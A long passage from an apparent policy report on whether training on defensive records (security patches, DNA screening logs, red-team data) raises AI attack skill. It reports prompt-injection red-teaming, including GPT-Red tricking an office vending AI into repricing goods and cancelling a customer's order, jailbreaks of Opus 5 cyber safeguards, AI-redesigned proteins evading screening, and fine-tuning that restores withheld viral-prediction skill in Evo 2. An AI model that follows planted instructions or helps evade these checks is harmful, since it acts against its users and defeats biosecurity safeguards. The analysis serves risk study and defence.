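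Opus 5 may have done so well here because the institute's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and nobody responds to the attack. Getting through them takes planning and persistence, which a model can learn from any long task. CyScenarioBench also tests multi-stage attacks, but its networks react to them, and Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap there.

A later release suggests that exploit skill can rise without an improvement in finding flaws. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 completed exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials and 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs. It also got full marks on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets, up from 13. But it found flaws in 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. It is also possible that all three models levelled off just below 80% because the remaining targets are unusually hard.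 In that case, the test can't show whether Opus 5 is as good at finding flaws as the Mythos models.

### What else could explain the scores

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests it is smaller. A larger model might be better at finishing an exploit because it can keep track of more details, even if neither model had special training.

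Anthropic also hasn't disclosed whether it trained Mythos 5 on security tasks. Its system cards describe both models' training data in the same broad terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The about 45% of the Firefox gap that Opus 5 didn't close could therefore come from security training, model size or some other difference.

Opus 5 may also have picked up useful security habits from its synthetic coding examples, if a model with strong attack skills wrote some of them. Its training data could also have described some of the Firefox flaws used in the test. Its knowledge extends to May 2026, two months after Anthropic published a detailed account of exploiting one of the flaws that Claude had found. CyScenarioBench avoids this problem because Irregular built the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Opus 5 gained only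 9.3 points on that benchmark, although it also measures a different skill from the Firefox test.

"Cyber tasks" is also a vague term. Developers train coding models on bug repairs, and some bugs are security flaws. Developers might disagree about whether a task in which the model adds a missing length check is ordinary coding or security training. Anthropic's description could be accurate even if Opus 5 practised many such repairs.

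The comparison shows that broad training can produce a lot of attack skill, but it doesn't isolate what defensive work contributes. It does make a large effect from defenders' patches less likely, because general training had already brought Opus 5 level or nearly level with Mythos 5 at the steps practised most in patching sessions. Opus 5 had more room to improve at completing exploits, and penetration testers' records are more likely than patches to teach that skill.

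In an older study, Zhuo and colleagues concluded that skills such as debugging "do not transfer to cybersecurity tasks". They had tested SWE-agent-LM, a group of smaller models that other researchers had trained to solve software engineering tasks, and the models did badly on capture-the-flag challenges. But when Zhuo and colleagues inspected the sessions, they found that the models were failing to follow basic instructions. The narrow training had probably damaged the models' ability to work in an unfamiliar setting, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model that can still follow instructions benefits from learning to debug.

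### An attempt to hold attack skill down

Anthropic tried to limit attack skill in Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after announcing Project Glasswing. According to ITPro, the company said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to lower the model's cybersecurity skill without reducing its other abilities.

The effort may have had a small effect. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the known flaws in CyberGym, a test in which the model gets a description of a flaw and must trigger it. Opus 4.6 scored 74%, according to Epoch AI. The blogger thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also judged the two models' security skills to be similar, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall. Security skill would normally have risen too, so holding it level could count as a partial success. But there's no public score for an Opus 4.7 trained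 without the effort, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much difference it made.

In any case, the effect didn't last. The next model, Opus 4.8, was only slightly more capable than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index of general ability, at 155.5 against 154.1. But Anthropic reports that it was clearly better at several security tests:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% |
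| Firefox: at least partial progress | 35.2% | 68.8% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 |

(The ExploitBench score for Opus 4.8 is slightly lower here than in the earlier table because Anthropic later ran more trials.) The two models were roughly equal on OSS-Fuzz.

Perhaps the effort had suppressed Opus 4.7's attack skill and Anthropic then dropped that effort. Or perhaps a small general improvement was enough to get Opus 4.8 past a difficult stage of the exploits. In either case, leaving security tasks out of Opus 4.8's training didn't keep its attack skill from rising.

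### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's attack skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, suspects that Anthropic trained it directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning. Millidge calls the idea "highly speculative" and claims no inside information, but gives several reasons for it:

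- Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than producing one, and there is an enormous amount of open-source software to practise on. Both make cyberattacks well suited to reinforcement learning.
- Anthropic already had environments for testing how dangerous its models were, and could have turned them into training tasks with little work.
- Mythos Preview improved enormously on security tests, substantially on coding tests and less elsewhere. In Millidge's experience, a large jump in one skill usually comes from training on that skill.

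Epoch AI confirmed that the improvement was uneven. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws was weaker. In May 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

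Epoch AI also points out that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at security as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version released to Glasswing's partners was much better. The model therefore seems to have gained much of its skill late in training. That fits Millidge's account, since developers usually do reinforcement learning after pretraining. It also fits Anthropic's, because reinforcement learning on ordinary coding and long tasks happens at the same stage.

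The Opus 5 results weaken Millidge's third argument. Opus 5 went from 2 full exploits to 99 on ExploitBench. If Anthropic's description of its training is accurate, a model can suddenly become much better at attacks without practising them. Targeted training has also had mixed results at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6-Cyber didn't always beat the general model at building exploits.

However, Opus 5 nearly matches Fable 5 at coding but finishes far fewer exploits than Mythos 5. The difference probably comes from something other than ordinary coding skill, plausibly targeted practice. Mythos Preview could have gained most of its skill from general training and become reliable through practice at attacks.

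Millidge's account also relies on transfer. Reinforcement learning works only if a model sometimes succeeds, because it needs successes to learn from. Millidge thinks Mythos Preview's coding skills gave it those first successes. If so, training on defensive work could make a model easier to train for attack later, even if it doesn't immediately improve the model's attack score.

Millidge also expected other developers to reach a similar level within a year using existing open models, because the main constraint was good training environments rather than model size. If so, defenders' records would matter mostly as a source of realistic tasks, and the number of records a company collects would be a poor measure of the risk.

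### A model trained to locate flaws

A better test of defensive training would start with a model that had learned only defensive tasks. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues at Cisco (2026) came close to building one in *Antares*. They trained three small models, with 350 million, one billion and three billion parameters, to find which files in a codebase contain a flaw. Each model is given only the general category of weakness, such as code injection, and can search and read files but can't change anything or use the network.

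Training began with fine-tuning on a mix of security reasoning (71.5%), records of searching through code (15.4%) and general research tasks (13.1%). Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for naming the right files. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed files and wrong guesses. The largest of these models scored near zero before training, 0.198 after fine-tuning and 0.223 after reinforcement learning. GLM-5.2, a general open model about 250 times larger, scored 0.186.

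Some of the skill carried over to other work. The largest Antares model did nearly as well at finding the code behind ordinary software bugs as a slightly larger model from CodeScout, a family trained for that task. It also improved at tasks that require using several tools in sequence. CodeScout's skill did not carry over to security, where its 14-billion-parameter model scored only 0.044 at locating flaws. For small models, security practice seems to help with general code search more than practice at general code search helps with security.

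Vijay and colleagues tested transfer to code search and tool use, but not to exploit development. They describe Antares as dual-use because it can locate exploitable flaws in any codebase, and their terms forbid offensive use. They released the two smaller models and kept the largest for internal use. Withholding it probably does little to limit misuse, because the released one-billion-parameter model scored 0.209, almost as high as the largest model.

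Running Antares on Anthropic's exploit tests wouldn't show whether learning to defend had taught it to attack either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model, produced no full exploits on the Firefox test, so Antares would almost certainly score zero both before and after its training, even if some skill had carried over.

### A pair of models trained for attack and defence

In May 2026, SuperIntel described two security models that are closer to the right size. Dahiya and colleagues trained both from the same open model, which has 80 billion parameters. The attack model learned from generated records of finding ways into a system, checking that they worked and getting around defences. The defence model learned from records of assessing flaws, tracing their causes, writing patches and detecting attacks.

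This setup provides most of what an experiment on transfer would need. Researchers could give the defence model, the attack model and the original model the same attack tasks. If the defence model did better than the original, some of its defensive training had carried over to attack, and the attack model's score would show how much direct practice could achieve. But the main results don't include that comparison. Dahiya and colleagues tested the defence model on judging whether code was vulnerable, and used the attack model to probe web applications.

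One argument is that the same model can't be the best at both defense and attack. A defensive model has to be cautious to avoid false alarms, and on this view that caution would make it refuse to write exploits. But a model's willingness to attack is separate from its ability to do so, and a later developer or an attacker could remove the reluctance with further training. Mythos Preview is also a counterexample, since it was the best exploit builder in Epoch AI's comparison and raised relatively few false alarms.

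### The missing experiment

To measure how much defensive training contributes to attack skill, a researcher could make several copies of one model and give each the same amount of extra training on different work:

- **Ordinary coding:** the model adds features and repairs bugs that have nothing to do with security. This is the control.
- **Finding flaws:** the model locates security flaws and shows that they are real, but never develops them into attacks.
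- **Fixing flaws:** the model gets a known flaw and writes a patch, which earns a reward if it passes the tests.
- **Building exploits:** the model practises attacks directly, which shows how much improvement is possible.

All four copies should use the same tools during training, or a copy could fail just because the test looked unfamiliar. The researcher would then switch off refusals and test each copy on all six steps of security work, using flaws published after the model's training data ended. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the difference between copies was due to chance.

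Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control model fixes 40% of test flaws and the model trained on fixing them manages 52%, a gain of 12 points. On the attack test, the control completes 10% of the exploits and the fixing model 13%, a gain of 3 points. The fraction that transfers is:

**3 ÷ 12 = 0.25**

Suppose a control model completes 10% of attack tasks, a model trained to fix flaws completes 13%, and a model trained directly on exploits completes 40%. Training on fixes would then have added 3 points, a tenth of the 30 points added by training on exploits.

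A starting model around the level of Opus 4.8, which completes some exploits but fails at most, would leave room for a difference to appear. A very small model would score zero on every exploit test, and Mythos 5.1 is already close to the maximum on the Firefox one. ExploitBench's 16 milestones would also show progress that fell short of a full exploit.

A fifth copy could train on realistic defensive records that include some working exploits. If it gained much more attack skill than the copies trained only on finding or only on fixing flaws, most of the danger would come from the exploits, which are a small part of the data.

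The researcher should also give the control and the two defensive models the same small amount of exploit training afterwards and see which learns fastest. Defensive practice might leave a model's attack score unchanged but halve the training it needs to become a good attacker. That would matter most for open-weight models, which attackers can train further.

Anthropic already has the tests, the graders and versions of its models without safeguards. It could publish the scores without releasing the exploits or the models. Academic researchers could run a smaller experiment on an open model, since Normann and colleagues trained theirs very cheaply. But a result from a small model might not hold for the largest ones, which seem to get much more of their security skill from general training.

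## Biological screening and design data

Records from DNA screening would probably add little to a later model's ability to design something dangerous. They are brief, nearly all of them concern harmless orders, and the hazards they do contain mostly resemble organisms that scientists have already described publicly. Conversations between vetted biologists and AI models contain far more for a model to learn from. Screening tools also create a danger even without usage data, because someone can use a program that recognises hazards to steer a design program towards them.

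### What screening records contain

Synthesis turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes it as the natural place for a safeguard. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

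Besides comparing the sequence with known hazards and having a person review any matches, a provider checks the customer. It sometimes asks for a further declaration, as *CRC-Screen* (2026) explains, and some providers ask the customer's local biosafety authority whether the customer may work with a particular organism. A provider that kept everything would have four kinds of record:

| Record | What it contains | What a model could learn from it |
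|---|---|---|
| Order | The sequence and the customer's details | What researchers order, but not whether it worked |
| Match | The hazard that the sequence resembles | What known hazards look like |
| Reviewer's decision | Approval or refusal, perhaps with a reason | How to judge whether a customer's purpose is plausible |
| Near miss | A suspicious order that passed, or a hazard that the software missed and someone caught later | Where the screening is weak |

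Near misses are the most sensitive of these, since they could help someone get a dangerous order past the check. But they are more useful for evading a particular screening tool than for designing a pathogen.

Dangerous orders are also rare. Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA, a free screening system, on more than 150,000 sequences that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. About 96% matched nothing on the hazard list. The system would have refused 0.41%, or roughly 600 sequences, and many of these seemed to come from single customers ordering variants of one gene. The researchers estimated that it would refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. By that estimate, a company that collected every refused order for a year would have fewer than 36,500 records.

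Every refused sequence in that test was closely related to the known hazard it matched. Public databases contain plenty of such sequences, so a developer would probably gain little from also training on the refused orders. The harmless orders might be more useful, because they include unpublished designs that customers regard as trade secrets. A model trained on them would learn what professionals choose to make, which could help with ordinary drug or enzyme design.

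A screening record also lacks the search, the mistakes and the test results that make the bank engineer's session useful for training. A DNA provider sees the finished sequence but normally not the designs the customer rejected, and it ships the molecule before anyone knows whether it works.

### What vetted biologists' sessions contain

A conversation with a vetted biologist is much closer to the bank engineer's session. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a model why a protein keeps clumping together, and the model suggests several causes. The researcher tests them in the lab, reports a week later which one was right, and asks for a new design. The session now contains a problem, some hypotheses and an experimental result that may not exist anywhere else.

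Both leading American companies offer this kind of access. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology questions, and that it was setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos models. Vetted organisations can now apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

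OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in areas where the same knowledge could help or harm. OpenAI monitors use of the program and still blocks answers associated with weapons, which keeps some of the most dangerous material out of the logs. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, has a separate application process.

The companies' promises to business customers about training presumably cover these sessions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out extra terms on approved uses, staff misconduct and reporting breaches. These terms don't mention training, but they form part of the customer's existing agreement with OpenAI, so the data rules in that agreement should apply. Some biologists use the models through other software, such as Benchling's laboratory software. Benchling's *Data Protection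 & Security* states that the companies supplying its AI models may not train on users' data.

Retention rules may be slightly stricter for life scientists than for security teams. Some security customers who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's new safeguards are available to them. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

Rising biology scores can't show whether any of these sessions were used for training. On a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. But Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't a Mythos model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. General progress could explain the whole rise, as it could for the security scores.

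### How a hazard detector can guide design

Many design programs propose candidates, score them and keep the best. A program that designs drugs adds points for the wanted effect on a disease and subtracts points for predicted toxicity, so it needs a good toxicity predictor. Anyone who controls the scoring could reward toxicity instead, and the predictor would then help the program find poisons.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and their co-authors reversed the toxicity penalty in the company's molecule generator. The exercise began as a thought experiment for a security conference and became what King's College London, where Lentzos worked, called a "computational proof" in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create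 new biochemical weapons* (2022). The university hoped the paper would be a wake-up call for the field.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) disputed the alarm, calling AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and pointing out that the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents. The demonstration showed that a program could propose harmful molecules, but making and using them is a separate problem, and someone able to solve it might have little need for a new molecule.

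The reversal also differs from the feedback loop because it required no records of customers' work. The company had built its toxicity predictor for a protective purpose, but the predictor was useful for harm as soon as it existed, so a promise not to train on usage data would have made no difference. The risk depended on who could run the predictor with a generator and change the scoring.

Most DNA screening checks for similarity to known sequences, so using it to guide design would mainly lead back to known hazards. A detector that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does would be a better safeguard, but also a better guide for designing hazards.

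Screening researchers are moving in that direction. *CRC-Screen* combines similarity with two other signals. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) builds a detector on the internal representations of Evo 2, an AI model that can also generate DNA, so the detector uses knowledge that a design model already has. Training on screening data would only have to make that knowledge easier to use, which is a smaller step than teaching a model biology from scratch.

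### Microsoft's test of screening software

Microsoft researchers and their partners showed that design tools had outpaced similarity screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested whether open-source AI programs could change the sequences of proteins of concern so that screening software would miss them, while keeping the proteins' function.

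The researchers sent the redesigned sequences to four developers of screening software. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that the tools failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers patched their software, each version missed only a few percent.

These figures don't show how many working toxins would have got through, because the study was done entirely on computers and the researchers used software to predict which redesigned proteins would fold properly. The patches improved detection most clearly for the variants that seemed likely to keep their original function, which are the ones that matter. Even so, if someone generated enough variants, the few percent still missed could be a lot of sequences.

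The project's partners treated the weakness the way security researchers treat an unpatched software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially for ten months on testing methods and fixes, and published only after the fixes were in wide use.

They still had a dangerous dataset, since it linked redesigned proteins to the tools that had missed them. Microsoft arranged for IBBIS, a non-profit organisation that works on biosecurity, to control access:

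- IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive software.
- Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- Approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.
- IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. Its public account doesn't mention whether the agreements forbid training a model on the data. Non-disclosure terms would presumably stop a user from releasing such a model, but an explicit ban would be clearer.

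The study is the best example here of defensive biology producing data with some value to an attacker. But the data has limited value for training a design model, because the open-source programs could already produce the variants and a developer could generate more without the dataset. The record of which tools missed which variants would be hard to replace, but the patches have made much of it out of date.

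### Whether extra data restores withheld skill

Evo 2 shows that the choice of biological data affects what a model can do, so training on screening records could be harmful. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from all kinds of life. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

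The exclusion worked as far as the developers could tell. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses, and that attempts to make it generate harmful viral proteins produced sequences the team called "effectively random". *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes that the makeup of a dataset shapes what a model can do. It warns that outsiders can't easily judge a model if its developer has private data.

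But anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on 110 genomes of the kind its developers had withheld. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested both copies and the original on a prediction task relevant to misuse, using a virus absent from the training data of all three.

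| Model | Score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Original Evo 2 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the withheld kind of virus | 0.59 |
| A specialised tool built for this task | 0.8 |

The extra data closed about 30% of the gap between chance and the specialised tool (0.09 ÷ 0.3). This is stronger evidence than most of the software studies provide, because the control shows that the gain came from the kind of data and not just from more training. But an attacker who wanted this prediction would do better with the existing specialised tool. The fine-tuned model also predicted the sequences of unseen viruses slightly better than the control, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Black and colleagues didn't test whether the model could generate viruses. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA it could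 read at once, which may have lowered its scores.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2's recovery of the ability to predict viral sequences depends on how closely the new training data matches the target viruses. Less than an hour of training on a single high-end chip restored this ability for close relatives of the viruses in the new data. For more distant relatives, much longer training reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20% in one case and did not significantly reduce it in another.

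Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Longer fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is close to the score of a model whose developers hadn't filtered any viruses out of its training data, but the researchers call the result modest and "not readily exploitable" for harm.

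The researchers got almost the same correlation, 0.159, on a similar test without fine-tuning, by applying a simple statistical method to the model's internal representations. Evo 2 had apparently learned some of the relevant patterns from the other genomes in its training data. So the exclusion had partly hidden the skill rather than prevented it, and the fine-tuning data contributed less to restoring it than the before-and-after scores suggest. Filtering may be more durable in language models, since those in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) seem to have withstood more fine-tuning than earlier researchers had tried.

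Both Evo 2 studies measured prediction. The closest evidence on generation comes from work with harmless viruses. Scientists gave a model called Evo extra training on one family of viruses that infect only bacteria, then used it to design new ones (The New York Times, 2026). They made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 (5.6%) produced working viruses. Some of these multiplied faster than the natural virus the team had based the work on.

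The result shows that a general DNA model plus a well-chosen set of genomes can produce designs that work. The article reports no comparison with designs from a model that lacked the extra genomes, so the result doesn't establish how much they contributed. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist who wasn't involved, said the new viruses were very similar to natural ones.

These studies make it plausible that training on the right biological data can increase a dangerous skill. But they used collections of whole genomes, and Black and colleagues took theirs from public sources. A log of DNA orders would be a poor substitute. A developer who had decided to train on dangerous viruses wouldn't need the log, and one who had decided to exclude them would have to filter the log along with the other training data.

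### Screening without readable records

SecureDNA shows that a screening service can leave very little to train on. Its designers wanted to protect customers' trade secrets and to keep the hazard list from people who might misuse it. The system works in four steps:

1. Software at the DNA provider cuts the order into short pieces.
2. It scrambles each piece using a secret key. Several separate servers hold parts of the key and help with the scrambling, but they never see the pieces.
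3. The provider sends the scrambled pieces to a database of hazards that the system has scrambled in the same way.
4. The database looks for identical entries and returns a verdict of accepted, alert or denied.

An ordinary scrambling method wouldn't be enough, because there are few enough possible short pieces that someone could scramble them all and look up the answers. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many pieces anyone can scramble, and nobody can reconstruct the key without breaking into several servers at about the same time.

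The database operator learns the length of an order and which scrambled entries it matched, but can't read the sequence. The customer gets a verdict without seeing the hazard list, except that the system identifies the matching hazard if it is already public. When Baum and colleagues described the system in 2024, this exception applied to every entry in the database.

SecureDNA does keep a count of the matches associated with each provider's or machine's certificate, because an unusual pattern could mean that someone is trying to work out what is on the hazard list. When an approved laboratory orders a listed hazard, the system also notifies the lab's head, its biosafety authority and its lawyers. A developer could use the match counts to train a detector of suspicious behaviour, but the counts contain no biological data that would improve a design model.

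The protection is limited because the DNA provider still needs the readable order to make the molecule. SecureDNA removes one large central collection of orders, but each provider could still keep its own and train on it. The protection also depends on the software working as intended. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in how the system's parts confirmed each other's identity, which a later version fixed.

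There is also pressure to keep more data. Baum and colleagues suggest that companies offering protein design tools online could log hazardous designs so that screeners would recognise them later. If the log were readable, it would be much more dangerous to train on than a list of DNA orders, because it would contain new designs that aren't in any public database. In the same paper, they propose a safer way to keep old orders, which is to encrypt them and give the keys to trusted parties who would release the keys only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace a sequence, but a developer would have nothing useful to train on.

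### How the evidence compares with software security

None of these studies or company documents describes training a general or design model on screening records. The nearest link is Rosalind Biodefense, a programme OpenAI launched in May 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the programme pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccine development among the intended uses.

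TokenFeed's *OpenAI gives governments a free AI that knows how pandemics work* adds that SecureDNA and another organisation, Fourth Eon, are using the model for DNA screening. The model would be helping screeners, but this isn't evidence that their records go back into training. If a screener pasted a customer's sequence into a prompt, though, that sequence would leave the encrypted system and become ordinary usage data. TokenFeed doesn't explain how SecureDNA uses the model, and SecureDNA could be using it only with public sequences or computer code.

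The case for the feedback loop is therefore weaker in biology than in software. In software, Zhuo and colleagues' work with public write-ups and Cursor's training on live use provide direct evidence for some of the links. The biology studies above report no comparable result for screening records, and the Evo 2 experiments show only that genome data can restore some predictive ability.

Checking whether a designed virus works is also much slower than checking an exploit, because someone has to make the virus and grow it. This slows any cycle in which a model learns from its own attempts and gives a DNA provider the chance to refuse the order.

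But the same difficulty makes good laboratory data harder to replace. A biology developer can generate designs as easily as Normann and colleagues generated practice machines, but can't generate knowledge of which designs work. If vetted biologists report their experimental results to a model, each session could produce a larger counterfactual gain than a typical security session, though there would be far fewer of them. The rules on training with those sessions therefore matter much more to the feedback loop in biology than what happens to the screening logs.

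## Data from testing AI models for misuse

Companies pay people to try to make AI models do harmful things, then use the records to make the models safer. Training on these records probably adds little attack skill to a general model. A model wrote the harmful answers, so they seldom contain anything new to its developer, and developers often use the records to train classifiers and to teach models to refuse. The main exception is the automated tester, a model that a developer trains to attack other models.

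### Who the testers are

Unlike penetration testers, misuse testers attack the AI model itself, trying to get it to help with something harmful. AI companies call this red teaming. Several groups do this work:

- **Contract workers:** Anthropic hires people through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models.
- **Specialist firms:** Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 and managed to complete one of the test tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none.
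- **Government evaluators:** OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute prototypes of its biological safeguards, along with "helpful-only" models that had some guardrails removed.
- **Bounty hunters:** OpenAI (2026) pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that defeats its whole biosafety challenge. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for similar finds through HackerOne.

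Ordinary businesses and public bodies buy testing too, from companies such as Scale.

A tester's record usually contains a prompt, the model's reply and a grade. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners with a background in reinforcement learning treated red teaming as an exploration problem, in which the tester searches a huge number of possible prompts for the few that succeed. Tests on helpful-only models probably produce the most harmful text, because those models seldom refuse.

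### What Scale's test set contains

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test that Scale ran in September 2026. People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability (such as reconnaissance and data theft) and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale gave the prompts to six models. A language model judged each reply and counted it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

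An open-weight model did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. The same prompts therefore produced roughly 810 usable attack answers from the open-weight model and fewer than 19 from each of the best two. The amount of harmful material in a testing dataset thus depends heavily on which model the testers attacked. Anyone who wanted such answers for training could also get them from a model that is free to download, so a company's private logs would add less.

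These percentages measure how often models answer the prompts, not the quality of their answers. A model that answers 44% of the prompts might still write worse attack code than one that refuses nearly all of them.

Scale's full scoring framework gives each conversation two scores. Graders score the request before reading the reply, because the same prompt looks innocent next to a harmless reply and malicious next to a dangerous one. They then score the reply by how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. Someone who gets an explanation of ransomware still has to write the program and find a target, while someone who gets working ransomware only has to find a target.

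Together, the scores determine how serious a finding is. When a model writes a working vulnerability scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a target.

Separate scores also make the records more useful for training. A single "violation" label doesn't show whether the request was harmful or whether the model gave a defender more than they needed. With both scores, a developer can treat each combination differently:

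| Request | Reply | How a developer could use the record |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | As an example of a good refusal |
| Harmful | Working attack code | To train a classifier, or to teach refusal after replacing the reply |
| Defensive | Useful help | As an example of help the model should give |
| Defensive | Refusal | As a mistake to correct |

A developer can also use the reply score to find the records that contain usable attack material and remove those replies before training a general model. But someone could use the same score to collect those replies, just as the drug researchers' toxicity predictor could steer a design program towards poisons.

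### Training a classifier

Anthropic screens requests to Opus 5 for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules and added attacks from its own automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks, where an attacker could do more damage.

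Training a second-stage classifier is the least risky use of a tester's record, since it leaves the main model unchanged. If someone stole the classifier, the main danger would be that they could practise getting past it. A thief who wanted help writing exploits would do better to steal the main model.

### Training the main model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer changes the main model by training it to refuse harmful requests. *Command A* (2025), on a model from the Canadian company Cohere, describes how the company's own annotators and outside vendors label safety data. Refusal is the preferred answer in much of the training data, so Cohere has to balance it with legitimate requests that the model answers to keep the model from refusing too much.

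In fine-tuning, developers usually train the model to produce only the reply, not the request. A record that pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and leaves out the harmful answer, therefore teaches the model very little about attacking. When developers train on pairs of better and worse answers, the harmful answer may stay in the data as the worse one. Training then makes the model less likely to write that answer, but still exposes it to the full text.

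*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes adding requests and refusals to the pretraining text instead. A model in pretraining normally learns to predict all of its text, so it would also be trained to write the harmful requests. That shouldn't teach it much about attack methods, since people who ask for a method usually don't include it in the question.

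### Training an automated tester

A developer can also train a model to do the testers' job. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when it made a defender fail and rewarding the defenders when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

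The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, was very capable. In a reconstruction of an earlier contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It was also better at getting a coding agent to leak data than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had instructed to do the same job. When OpenAI tried GPT-Red on a real AI-run vending machine in its office, it got the AI to reprice an expensive item at 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

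This is direct evidence that training a tester can create a dangerous skill. But the skill is tricking AI agents, which is different from breaking into software. GPT-Red learned it mainly by practising against other models, and OpenAI says human testing can't supply enough varied attacks for this kind of training. A company's logs from human testers may therefore matter less than its ability to run such practice on a large scale.

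OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use its capabilities, but it does train public models on GPT-Red's attacks. It used them to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, and the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI also checked that this training hadn't reduced the model's general abilities, but didn't report whether GPT-5.6 had become better at writing such attacks itself. It may have, since learning to recognise attacks teaches a model something about what they look like, but learning to ignore them gives it no direct practice at writing them.

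### Whether a warning stops a model from learning

Harmful answers sometimes stay in training data with a label or a warning attached. What a model learns from them depends partly on whether the material contains a fact or a skill. A warning doesn't hide a fact. For example, a bleach label that warns against mixing bleach with ammonia also tells the reader that the mixture is dangerous. A skill, such as turning a software flaw into a working exploit, usually takes worked examples or practice, which a short warning doesn't provide.

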